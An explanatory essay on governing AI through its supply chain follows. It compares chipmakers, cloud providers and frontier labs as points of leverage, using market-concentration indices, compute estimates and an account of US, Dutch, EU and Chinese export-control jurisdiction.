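# Chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier labs compared as points of leverage for governing AI

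## The AI supply chain and the case for regulating it where suppliers are few

The AI supply chain is the set of industries that turn silicon, machinery and electric power into trained AI models. It has four main layers. Equipment makers and chip factories produce the silicon. Design firms design accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Cloud companies and other operators run those chips in data centers. Frontier labs, the companies at or near the leading edge of AI, use them to train models. At several points in the chain, a handful of firms supply everyone else, and at one point a single firm does. A stage with very few suppliers and no ready substitute is called a chokepoint.

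In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organizations and restricted exports of the machinery for making them. A year later it told American developers to report their largest training runs. Both measures rest on the idea that a government can change what AI developers do by acting on something they need and cannot easily replace. Chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier labs differ in how much of this leverage they offer and what a government can do with it.

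### From a lithography machine to a training run

An accelerator starts as a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, in a fabrication plant, or fab. The fab lays down a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the pattern for one layer of circuitry onto it and etches away the excess. It then repeats the process for the next layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's 2025 annual report, says that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes up to six months and hundreds of steps. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for the projection step, called lithography, which limits how small a chip's features can be.

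The limit follows a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. Advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33. ASML's *Making EUV* explains that this light comes from a plasma of tin. Dividing wavelength by NA gives 143 nanometres for DUV and 41 for EUV, so at the same k₁ an EUV machine prints features about three and a half times finer.

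No company other than ASML makes EUV machines. Fabs still need DUV as well. Even the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses EUV for only a handful of critical layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. DUV can also partly replace EUV if a fab exposes the same layer several times with the older light, though this adds steps and yields fewer working chips per wafer. A government that blocks EUV alone therefore makes advanced chips costlier for its target without putting them out of reach. Nobody can expand the supply of these machines quickly. In October 2026 ASML warned that its planned output would not fully meet AI-driven demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026).

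TSMC buys the machines and runs the fabs that make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its customers design them. Nvidia, the American market leader in accelerators, owns no fabs and relies on TSMC to make the chips it designs. AMD competes with Nvidia directly, while Broadcom helps large data-center operators such as Google design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

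A processor that calculates faster than it can fetch data sits idle much of the time, so an accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Three firms make almost all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Joining the memory and processor on a shared base is a separate industrial step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of that too. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron then build the packaged chips into servers.

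The servers go to data centers. The biggest operators are the hyperscalers, very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. Labs are among their largest customers. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that by 2024 almost every start-up working on advanced AI had a "compute partnership" with a big American cloud provider, including Mistral, a French lab that had presented itself as a European champion.

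*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the AI supply chain as a network of specialised industries, in which trouble with one input can halt output far downstream even when every other component is available. This dependence gives regulators leverage, but it also spreads the harm from any regulatory mistake. Some companies also work in several layers of the supply chain. Google designs accelerators (its TPUs), runs a cloud business and owns a frontier lab, and Amazon and Microsoft have also designed AI chips for their own data centers. Export licences and customer checks apply to sales between a seller and a buyer, so they have little effect on a company that supplies itself.

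### Training, inference, weights and compute

An AI model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training means showing the network enormous quantities of data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Inference means running the finished model each time someone gives it a task.

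Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. The word can refer to a chip's speed, measured in operations per second, or to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 that show how the two are related. The training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second, and a training run might achieve 30% of that in practice. At that rate, the run would take roughly 19 million chip-hours, or about eleven weeks on 10,000 H100s.

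Running one copy of a frontier model takes far less compute than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run the model. Across the whole industry, inference uses more compute than training because it serves a huge number of users.

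Control over chips gives governments the most leverage before and during training, because a trained model is easy to copy. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall them, and even for a secret model, no known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy. After training, control over chips still gives governments some leverage over companies that serve millions of users, but almost none over a small group with a stolen or downloaded model. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI cannot suffice against the gravest harms, because the authorities would miss some copies, and someone could use a single copy to design a pathogen or computer virus that spreads far beyond the machine running the model.

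### What a government can do with compute

The same paper sorts the uses of compute in governance into three: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means learning who is developing powerful AI and at what scale, for instance by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers or by keeping an international register of AI chips. Allocation means changing who gets computing power, whether by subsidising chips for university researchers or by denying them to a rival. Enforcement means getting people to follow the rules. Proposals for it range from the familiar, such as a cloud company cutting off a customer who will not submit audit results, to the speculative, such as chips that cannot be linked in large numbers or a training run that cannot start until several parties have approved it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has shown the hardware versions to be feasible.

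Compute suits these purposes, on their account, because it is detectable, quantifiable, excludable and supplied by only a few firms. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building full of chips and the power supply to match. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The other ingredients of AI do worse in the paper's ratings.

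| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The table's entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once and pass it on for free, which makes access hard to restrict. The United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip in use for one job, however, is unavailable for another. The bottom row describes the models that frontier labs make, which are hard to see and count even though the small number of firms able to make them suggests a chokepoint.

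The ratings also combine two forms of excludability. A chip seller can refuse a customer only at the moment of sale, because the chip then belongs to the buyer. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, even halfway through a job.

Comparing layers requires two more properties, which Sastry and colleagues treat as limitations of the approach. Resistance to circumvention is how well a control withstands current attempts to evade it, such as smuggling chips, buying uncontrolled ones in bulk or renting controlled ones in another country. Durability is how long the control stays effective despite substitutes, technical change and political reversal. Political reversal can be the fastest of these. The American reporting rule of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months before a new president revoked the order behind it. Chipmaking equipment lasts much longer. ASML estimates that about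 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A country that already has older machines can therefore keep using them after a ban on new sales, but a country without them cannot quickly build up a stock.

Several of the nineteen people who wrote the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI. Four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, acknowledge this in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call suspicion of a bias toward AI developers "healthy". The proposals do not obviously favor OpenAI, since several would subject its own training runs to regulatory oversight. The suspicion carries more weight on the question of which layer of the supply chain should bear the burden of regulation, because a lab may well prefer rules that fall on its suppliers.

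### The argument in four premises

Stripped down, the case for governing AI through its suppliers runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI capability needs a large amount of compute.
2. A government can see that compute, count it and withhold it from a chosen user.
3. The suppliers of that compute are few, and a willing government can reach them.
4. Substitutes will not arrive while the government still needs the control.

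If all four premises hold, a government can regulate the suppliers to influence who builds dangerous AI and on what terms. Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. For example, even a complete monopoly on chips would give a government little control if dangerous models stopped needing many chips. If the premises are only partly true, regulation delays dangerous AI or makes it more expensive to build.

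A long record supports the first premise. The compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years to 2024, and developers kept paying for more because performance improved predictably with it. But there are awkward exceptions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, at least a hundred times less than GPT-4. Researchers stripped the safety training from an open-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and one chip. The strength of the premise depends largely on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a fixed level of ability. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a fixed level, but the most advanced models have stayed expensive to train.

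On the second premise, data centers are hard to hide, but it is hard to see what customers use them for. Operators would have to monitor customers and report on them, which raises objections about privacy and trade secrets. The small number of chips involved supports the premise. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule about them therefore need not cover phones, cars or home computers.

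The third premise joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. A layer may have only one supplier, but that supplier may answer to a foreign government, as ASML does to the Dutch. The United States gets around this in part with its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The premise also requires a willing government, and the government with the best access to a dominant company is usually the one that profits most from its sales. Chipmakers have also been among the loudest critics of export controls.

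The fourth is the hardest to judge in advance. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and Barnett calls the present concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset" that states should actively preserve. Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agree that it is valuable but warn that it may not last, given China's sustained investment in its own chip industry. The control could also defeat itself, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make them and could eventually build a second supply chain beyond the reach of the governments that imposed the rule.

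These premises show at most that a government can regulate AI through compute, not that it should. Heim and colleagues warn that such regulation can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

### Three goals

Whether the premises are good enough depends on the government's aim. If it wants to slow a rival state, it relies most on withholding chips and on the absence of substitutes, because the rival is hostile, rich and outside its jurisdiction. But the government can tolerate leaks, because it succeeds if the rival has markedly less compute than it would otherwise have had.

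Checking that a lab develops its models safely depends more on information than on denying access, and smuggling is hardly a concern, because the lab is usually in the regulator's own country and has no wish to break the law. However, compute is only a rough guide to risk. A training run's FLOP count shows how large the run is, which can be a reason to look closer, but not whether the resulting model is safe.

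The most demanding goal is verifying a treaty in which rival states agree to limit AI development. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that warns of human extinction from AI, writes that the parties would have to gather all large clusters into monitored data centers, track every new chip from the factory, and convince one another that no hidden stock exists, including at military sites. Leaks that would barely weaken an export control could defeat the treaty if they added up to enough unmonitored chips for one large training run.

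The goals can also conflict at the same layer. Barnett wants export controls on chipmaking equipment because they keep the number of fabs small, which would give a future inspector fewer places to visit. Sastry and colleagues fear that cutting off compute might drive China to build its own equipment industry. If equipment controls had that effect, a policy meant to slow a rival would give treaty inspectors a second supply chain to monitor.

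## Concentration: how many suppliers each layer has

The case for governing AI through its suppliers assumes that the suppliers are few. Economists check such claims with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities also use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives the largest firms disproportionate weight. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 8,100 points. A single rival with the other 10% would add 100, and ten rivals with 1% each would add 10 in total.

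Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and 10,000 / 2,500 = 4. A market where one firm holds 90% has the equivalent of about 1.2 suppliers. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, or about five and a half equal firms. The previous threshold was 2,500.

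### From models up to lithography machines

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for several layers of the supply chain from market data as of July 2026. Akimitsu grades each figure by how directly the underlying quantity was observed, from official counts down to proxies, such as cloud revenue for installed computing capacity. Where a source groups small firms as "other", Akimitsu includes them in the market total but does not square their share, so each result is a lower bound.

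| Market | Largest shares | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

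Concentration increases toward the chip-manufacturing end of the supply chain, while regulators and commentators mostly watch the companies that build AI models. Memory falls in between. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% for its three makers would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174. Even equal shares would give about 3,333, the lowest possible score for three firms, which still counts as highly concentrated.

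### Counting models by use, release and compute

The lowest figure in the table rests on weak data. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies, so it leaves out ChatGPT use and direct purchases from labs. OpenRouter's customers probably spread their spending more widely than most, since the service makes switching easy.

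Akimitsu also counts frontier models by the organization that released them, which gives an index of about 490 for 2025, the same as if twenty developers had equal shares. Counting by country gives 5,539 for 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, but this figure is shaky because it covers only the 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, for an index of a little over 4,000. On either country figure, many companies compete in this layer, and nearly all of them come from two countries.

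Compute is a better guide to which labs can work at the frontier than a count of releases, which gives a minor lab's model the same weight as OpenAI's. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how much computing power each of five leading labs was using at the end of 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million, and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.62 million. If those five were the whole market, its concentration index would be about 2,200, well above the American threshold. The estimates have wide ranges, though, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

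The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that point, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15–20%. Those two have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years. A rule aimed at the two companies would then cover much more of the world's AI activity than it would now.

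### Who owns the chips

Akimitsu's cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud infrastructure, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the AI chips. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and nearly 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

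These shares imply an index of at least 1,150. Google contributes about 625 points, Meta's share of roughly 10% of the world's AI compute contributes 100, and the other three companies together add at least 430. The total is close to the cloud revenue index of 1,410, but the two cover different sets of firms. Meta, for instance, has no cloud business. All five companies are American, so an index by country would exceed 5,000.

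OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A table of owners therefore shows who could switch the machines off but largely leaves out two of the most important developers.

China's share of AI compute also depends on the unit of measurement. It rises from about 5% to about 11% when Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects regional shares, converts Epoch's data from operations per second to gigawatts of power. The difference implies that Chinese-owned chips draw about twice as much power per unit of computing as the world average.

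### Nvidia and the chips its customers design

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators but estimates that one firm, Nvidia, supplies 86% of them. That share alone would put the index near 7,400. Nvidia's lead is smaller when measured by computing power. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates, put its share above 60% in January 2026, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. By November its share was about 60%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). A 60% share adds 3,600 points to the index, less than half of what an 86% share adds.

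The most likely explanation is that market trackers count chips that one company sells to another, while Epoch also counts those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. The 86% figure is close to Nvidia's share of the market that a start-up buying accelerators faces. A government that controlled only Nvidia's sales would miss about two-fifths of the world's AI computing power. These figures are estimates, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which discloses a good deal, and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

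Companies are also starting to sell their in-house chips to outside buyers. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total and about a tenth of the AI compute sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. AMD's chips had begun to win over customers before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that autumn, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

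Buyers who switch from Nvidia to Google or AMD still depend on the layers beneath Nvidia. Competing accelerators use different proportions of the same three scarce inputs, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists as high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and leading-edge logic. Switching therefore weakens a rule imposed only on Nvidia, but a rule imposed on TSMC or the memory makers remains mostly effective.

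### Ties that market shares miss

A concentration index treats every firm as independent, whereas *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records the ties between firms. The researchers started from 36 model developers, ran automated web searches for deals and partnerships, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents published between November 2022 and October 2026. After filtering, the network contained 4,520 organizations. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check the sources for four others, and the last had one wrong detail.

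They then computed an HHI from each company's share of the recorded relationships. Compute and hardware was the most concentrated layer, with 740 firms as concentrated as 18 equal-sized ones would be. Models came next, with 1,204 firms as concentrated as 28 equal-sized ones. These numbers are not comparable with Akimitsu's, because a small pilot project can count for as much as a billion-dollar supply contract, but both sets of numbers show that hardware is more concentrated than models.

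Cen and colleagues scored organizations by who supplies whom, and TSMC ranked furthest upstream. ASML, which TSMC depends on, was not in the top six. The researchers' search began with model developers and relied on public, mostly English-language documents, so the map is probably least complete and least reliable for equipment makers, where market concentration is highest.

The data are more useful for showing links between layers. ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral in 2025 for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee, so the only maker of EUV machines now owns part of a leading European lab. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months of the data, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Some ties run through third parties. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company. G42 helped found the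 investment firm MGX, which then invested in OpenAI.

Such ties can help or hinder a regulator. A government with authority over Microsoft also has authority over a major investor in OpenAI. But a cloud company that obeyed an order to cut off a lab it partly owns would damage its own investment. This conflict of interest, which market-share figures don't capture, gives it a reason to delay or contest the order.

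Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, because the busiest tenth of companies accounted for a growing share of the recorded relationships. But the equal-firms figure also rose, which suggests that concentration is falling. The safest reading is that the number of companies in the network is growing and the largest are making deals faster than the newcomers.

### Why few suppliers do not guarantee leverage

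All these figures depend on how the market is defined. EUV lithography scores 10,000 because its market includes only EUV machines. A market for "machines that can print advanced chips" would also include DUV tools, which can partly replace them. Akimitsu defends the narrow definition, arguing that each of these steps has few or no ready substitutes. That is true for a chipmaker competing on price at the leading edge, but less so for a chipmaker cut off by one government and backed by another that is willing to pay for a worse method.

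Whether a lab can replace a supplier also depends on the state of the market. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing capacity. A lab with that many suppliers could normally survive losing one. But hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint that new factories will take years to relieve. A lab that loses a supplier during a shortage may find no other with spare capacity. A government can therefore have more leverage in 2026 than in a year of surplus, even if the concentration index is the same.

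A government can apply pressure by withholding an input or by raising its price. The effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If a material that makes up 1% of a chip's cost doubled in price, the chip would cost only about 1% more to make. Akimitsu concludes that the danger from such inputs lies in losing them altogether, so being able to withhold them gives a government much more leverage than taxing them. By contrast, servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data center, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites, so a 10% levy on them would add about 6% to that cost.

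A government also needs a supplier that it can compel. Competition authorities can block a merger between two cloud companies, but they cannot create a second EUV manufacturer or compel the refiners in China that produce about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. That near-monopoly gives China a means of retaliation. Cloud infrastructure falls below the US threshold for high concentration, yet the US government has jurisdiction over the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute. That may be more useful to Washington than a monopoly in another country.

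Squaring the shares also gives little weight to small suppliers, which matter to a regulator who needs complete coverage. A rule that bound only those five companies would leave out 29% of the world's AI compute, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would fill several hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s, each large enough to train a model like GPT-4. Those chips belong to many owners, and many are not for rent, but a customer refused by all five companies would need to find only one other seller with enough of them.

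## Jurisdiction: which government can reach which supplier

A chokepoint is useful only to a government that can give orders to the company that occupies it. The Dutch government can stop ASML from exporting a machine by refusing a licence, but Washington first needs a legal connection between that machine and the United States. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that trade, finance and communication have come to run through a few hubs, mostly because companies wanted scale and convenience, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to coerce others.

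Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a network hub under its jurisdiction. In the chokepoint effect, the state cuts an adversary off from the hub. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one guard can watch everyone, the state uses the hub to gather information. In Sastry and colleagues' work on compute, allocation corresponds closely to the first effect and visibility to the second.

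Both effects require jurisdiction over the hub, and where the hubs are in several countries, those governments have to cooperate. A state also needs domestic legal power to demand records if it wants to gather information. To deny access, it needs the power to order companies to refuse customers and an agency to enforce the order.

Two cases, SWIFT and the internet, show why institutions matter. SWIFT, the messaging system that nearly all large banks use for payments, has its headquarters near Brussels. But the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it controlled SWIFT only when every member state agreed to formal sanctions, with American prodding. In the internet case, the United States collected vast amounts of data from American technology companies over its allies' objections, but it had no law that let it order those companies to cut off other countries.

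Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, and chips differ from bank messages in what it takes to leave the dominant supplier. A bank that wants to leave SWIFT must persuade thousands of other banks to move with it, whereas a chipmaker that wants to do without ASML needs a different machine. Building that machine is extremely hard, but a single rich state can work on it alone.

### Home governments

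| Layer | Leading suppliers | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Advanced chip fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Large clouds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | United States |
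| Gallium and rare-earth refining | Chinese refiners | China |

No government has direct authority over the whole chain. The United States has jurisdiction over the layers closest to the finished model, while its allies have jurisdiction over the chokepoints with the fewest suppliers. China controls some of the raw materials and has its own chip designers, cloud providers and labs. Some companies answer to more than one government. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its head office in London, so Britain could regulate it too.

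### How the United States applies its law to goods made abroad

The United States responds to this geography by applying its law to goods as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, decides which goods are "subject to" the American rules. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and, under two separate tests, many goods that foreign companies make abroad.

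Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product comes under American law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran. If a European company sells a $10 million machine to a Chinese factory, the machine is covered under this rule if it contains $3 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $2 million.

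For some goods BIS has cut the threshold to zero, including, in 2023, certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch trade publication, reported that the American rule covered machines that align one chip layer with the next to within 2.4 nanometres, while the Dutch rule covered only those that align to within 1.5. ASML therefore needed American approval for machines that the Dutch government let it sell freely. Accurate alignment matters because a fab without EUV has to expose the same layer several times.

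The zero threshold exempted any country that put the same equipment on its own control list. Japan had done this in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. The Dutch could therefore either adopt the control themselves or have the United States apply it to their company.

The foreign direct product rule concerns how a company makes a product, so it can cover a chip that contains no American parts. It applies in three steps to a chip that a Chinese firm designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan.

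1. The first step concerns production. The chip meets this test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also meets it if the fab, or any machine essential to the fab's work, is itself such a product. A single American testing machine on the production line can be enough.
2. The next step concerns the product and the customer, and the test differs between versions of the rule. One version covers AI chips above a set performance. Another, which BIS introduced in August 2020, covers any product, however ordinary, if certain companies are party to the sale. BIS marks these companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. Huawei is one of them.
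3. A chip that passes both tests is subject to American law. The seller must then find out whether this particular sale needs a licence, and if it does, BIS grants or refuses one.

TSMC can sell an ordinary chip to a German carmaker without a US licence, but it needs one to sell the same chip to Huawei.

In December 2024, BIS extended the method to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign machine for certain Chinese fabs can now come under American law just because it contains a chip that some fab made with American equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so the rule's practical effect depends largely on exemptions for allied countries. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, notes that exports from Japan are not exempt from the rules on AI chips or from the main rules on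 Entity List companies.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, obeys these rules because it has a great deal to lose. BIS can cut an offender off from American goods and technology, as it did with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. TSMC also needs American machines to run its fabs and American designers to buy its chips. The rules are strongest against companies tied to the United States. A Chinese toolmaker that has stopped buying from American suppliers has little reason to comply.

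American law can also apply to a customer outside its home country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that advanced AI chips need a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends this requirement to data centers that give such companies remote access to significant computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

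The same rules that restrict exports also produce information about chip buyers. When a contract fab exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes the chip is a restricted data-center chip unless the fab can show otherwise. The fab has to find out who its customers are and what they are making, so BIS, an American agency, gets checks done in Taiwan that it has no power to carry out itself.

### The same supply chain seen by four regulators

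The US federal government can reach more layers than any other government. It can give direct orders to chip designers, clouds and labs, and it can use the two rules against foreign fabs and toolmakers. Its institutions are much stronger for controlling exports than for regulating safety at home. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS a standing power to restrict goods, technology and customers without first inviting public comment, while the short-lived reporting rule for American developers rested on an executive order. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington has jurisdiction over the labs but has built fewer of the institutions it needs to use it.

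The Netherlands has one very strong lever. It can deny a country new EUV machines on its own by refusing export licences. The Dutch government also knows where ASML sends the machines, but it can't tell from this who trains which model. A refusal today affects the supply of AI chips only after the fabs would have installed the machine and started production. The United States also claims jurisdiction over the same machines, which limits how freely the Dutch can act. The two governments have disagreed over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to align allies' equipment controls with American ones.

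The EU cannot simply use Dutch leverage over ASML. Its member states share a common control list for goods with military uses, but national governments decide on individual export licences. Brussels is therefore in much the same position towards ASML as it was towards SWIFT, with the hub on its territory and the decisive powers elsewhere. The EU's own strength is access to its market, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate source of power from control over a hub. They note that the EU uses its influence well where its institutions are strong, as in privacy law. A lab that wants European customers has to accept European law on AI models, wherever it trains them. But a lab can choose not to release a model in Europe, and European law then has little hold over what it does with that model elsewhere.

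Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, but the state cannot stop Nvidia from exporting chips because the US constitution makes foreign trade a federal matter. California can regulate how companies behave within the state, and it has passed a law on frontier labs. Labs are the layer it can govern best, largely for lack of better options, though Congress could override its rules.

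A government that wants to slow a rival will look for the narrowest chokepoint it can control. For the US and Dutch governments, that chokepoint is far up the supply chain. The EU and California lack that option. To oversee AI developers, they regulate the labs because that is the layer their laws can reach, even though it has the most suppliers.

### China's counter-leverage

China can use the same method in the other direction. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals, including the dysprosium and terbium that go into high-performance magnets. It also barred exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organizations.

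On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organizations. Until then a listed Chinese company could often trade through an unlisted subsidiary. In October China announced much broader export controls, which added five more rare earths, some refining technology, and certain battery materials and industrial diamonds. They also covered some foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths or depended on Chinese technology (Makhana Mornings, *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10*, 2026). These last provisions were China's counterparts to the US de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

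Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the Affiliates Rule to return on 10 November 2026 unless the agency acted. BIS expected the pause to save companies only 245 licence applications in the year. This is a poor measure of the rule's importance, because many sellers would rather drop a doubtful customer than apply for a licence.

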